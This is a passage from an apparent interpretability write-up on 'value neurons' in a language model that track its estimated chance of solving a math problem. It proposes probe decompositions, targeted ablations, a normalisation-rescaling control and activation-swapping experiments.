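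Xu and colleagues do offer a theoretical reason why a model might contain state value. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, the best policy chooses token $a$ in state $s$ with a probability that satisfies

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau},$$

where $Q^*$ is the value of choosing that token, $V^*$ is the value of the current state and $\tau$ is a constant. A good policy is therefore mathematically linked to a value function. But $V^*$ is the same for every token, and subtracting the same number from every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model can produce the right probabilities from $Q^*$ alone, so the equation gives no reason for later layers to read $V^*$. A real model might still compute it as a step toward $Q^*$.

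Finding what writes the signal should be fairly easy, because the value neurons are in early layers and the hidden state is a sum. For a linear probe with weights $w$ on the 36 coordinates, the prediction after layer 3 splits exactly into

$$w \cdot r^{(3)} = w \cdot r^{(0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(w \cdot a^{(i)} + w \cdot m^{(i)}\right),$$

apart from the probe's constant. Here $r^{(0)}$ is the token's initial vector, and $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs. A researcher can check which of the seven terms predicts success. If every prompt ends with the same template text, the first term is the same for every question, and anything the probe knows about the question must have arrived through attention. Looking at what those attention heads attend to might reveal whether they respond to the difficulty of the problem or to something simpler, such as the end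 of a long question.

The Mamba-2 result suggests a narrower intervention. Zeroing 36 coordinates removes 36 numbers, but state value is a single number. One could instead fix the weighted sum $w \cdot h$ at its average and leave everything else in the 36 coordinates unchanged. If the model depends on these coordinates for their estimate of success, this should do much of the damage that fixing all 36 at their averages does. If it does almost no damage, the model probably depends on them for something else, although the probe's weights might also point in slightly the wrong direction.

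Researchers can test for rescaling as they did with entropy neurons. They would zero the value neurons but keep the scaling factor in every later normalisation the same as in the intact run. If accuracy on MATH500 returned to near 75%, most of the damage would have come from the change in scale.

To measure how much of the model's response to its chances of success passes through the value neurons, one could swap activations, as in the agreement study, between two unfinished solutions to the same problem, one with a state value of 0.8 and one with 0.2. Swapping the whole hidden state at one position might change how often the model goes back to check its work. The measure would be the effect of swapping only the 36 value-neuron coordinates, as a share of that change.
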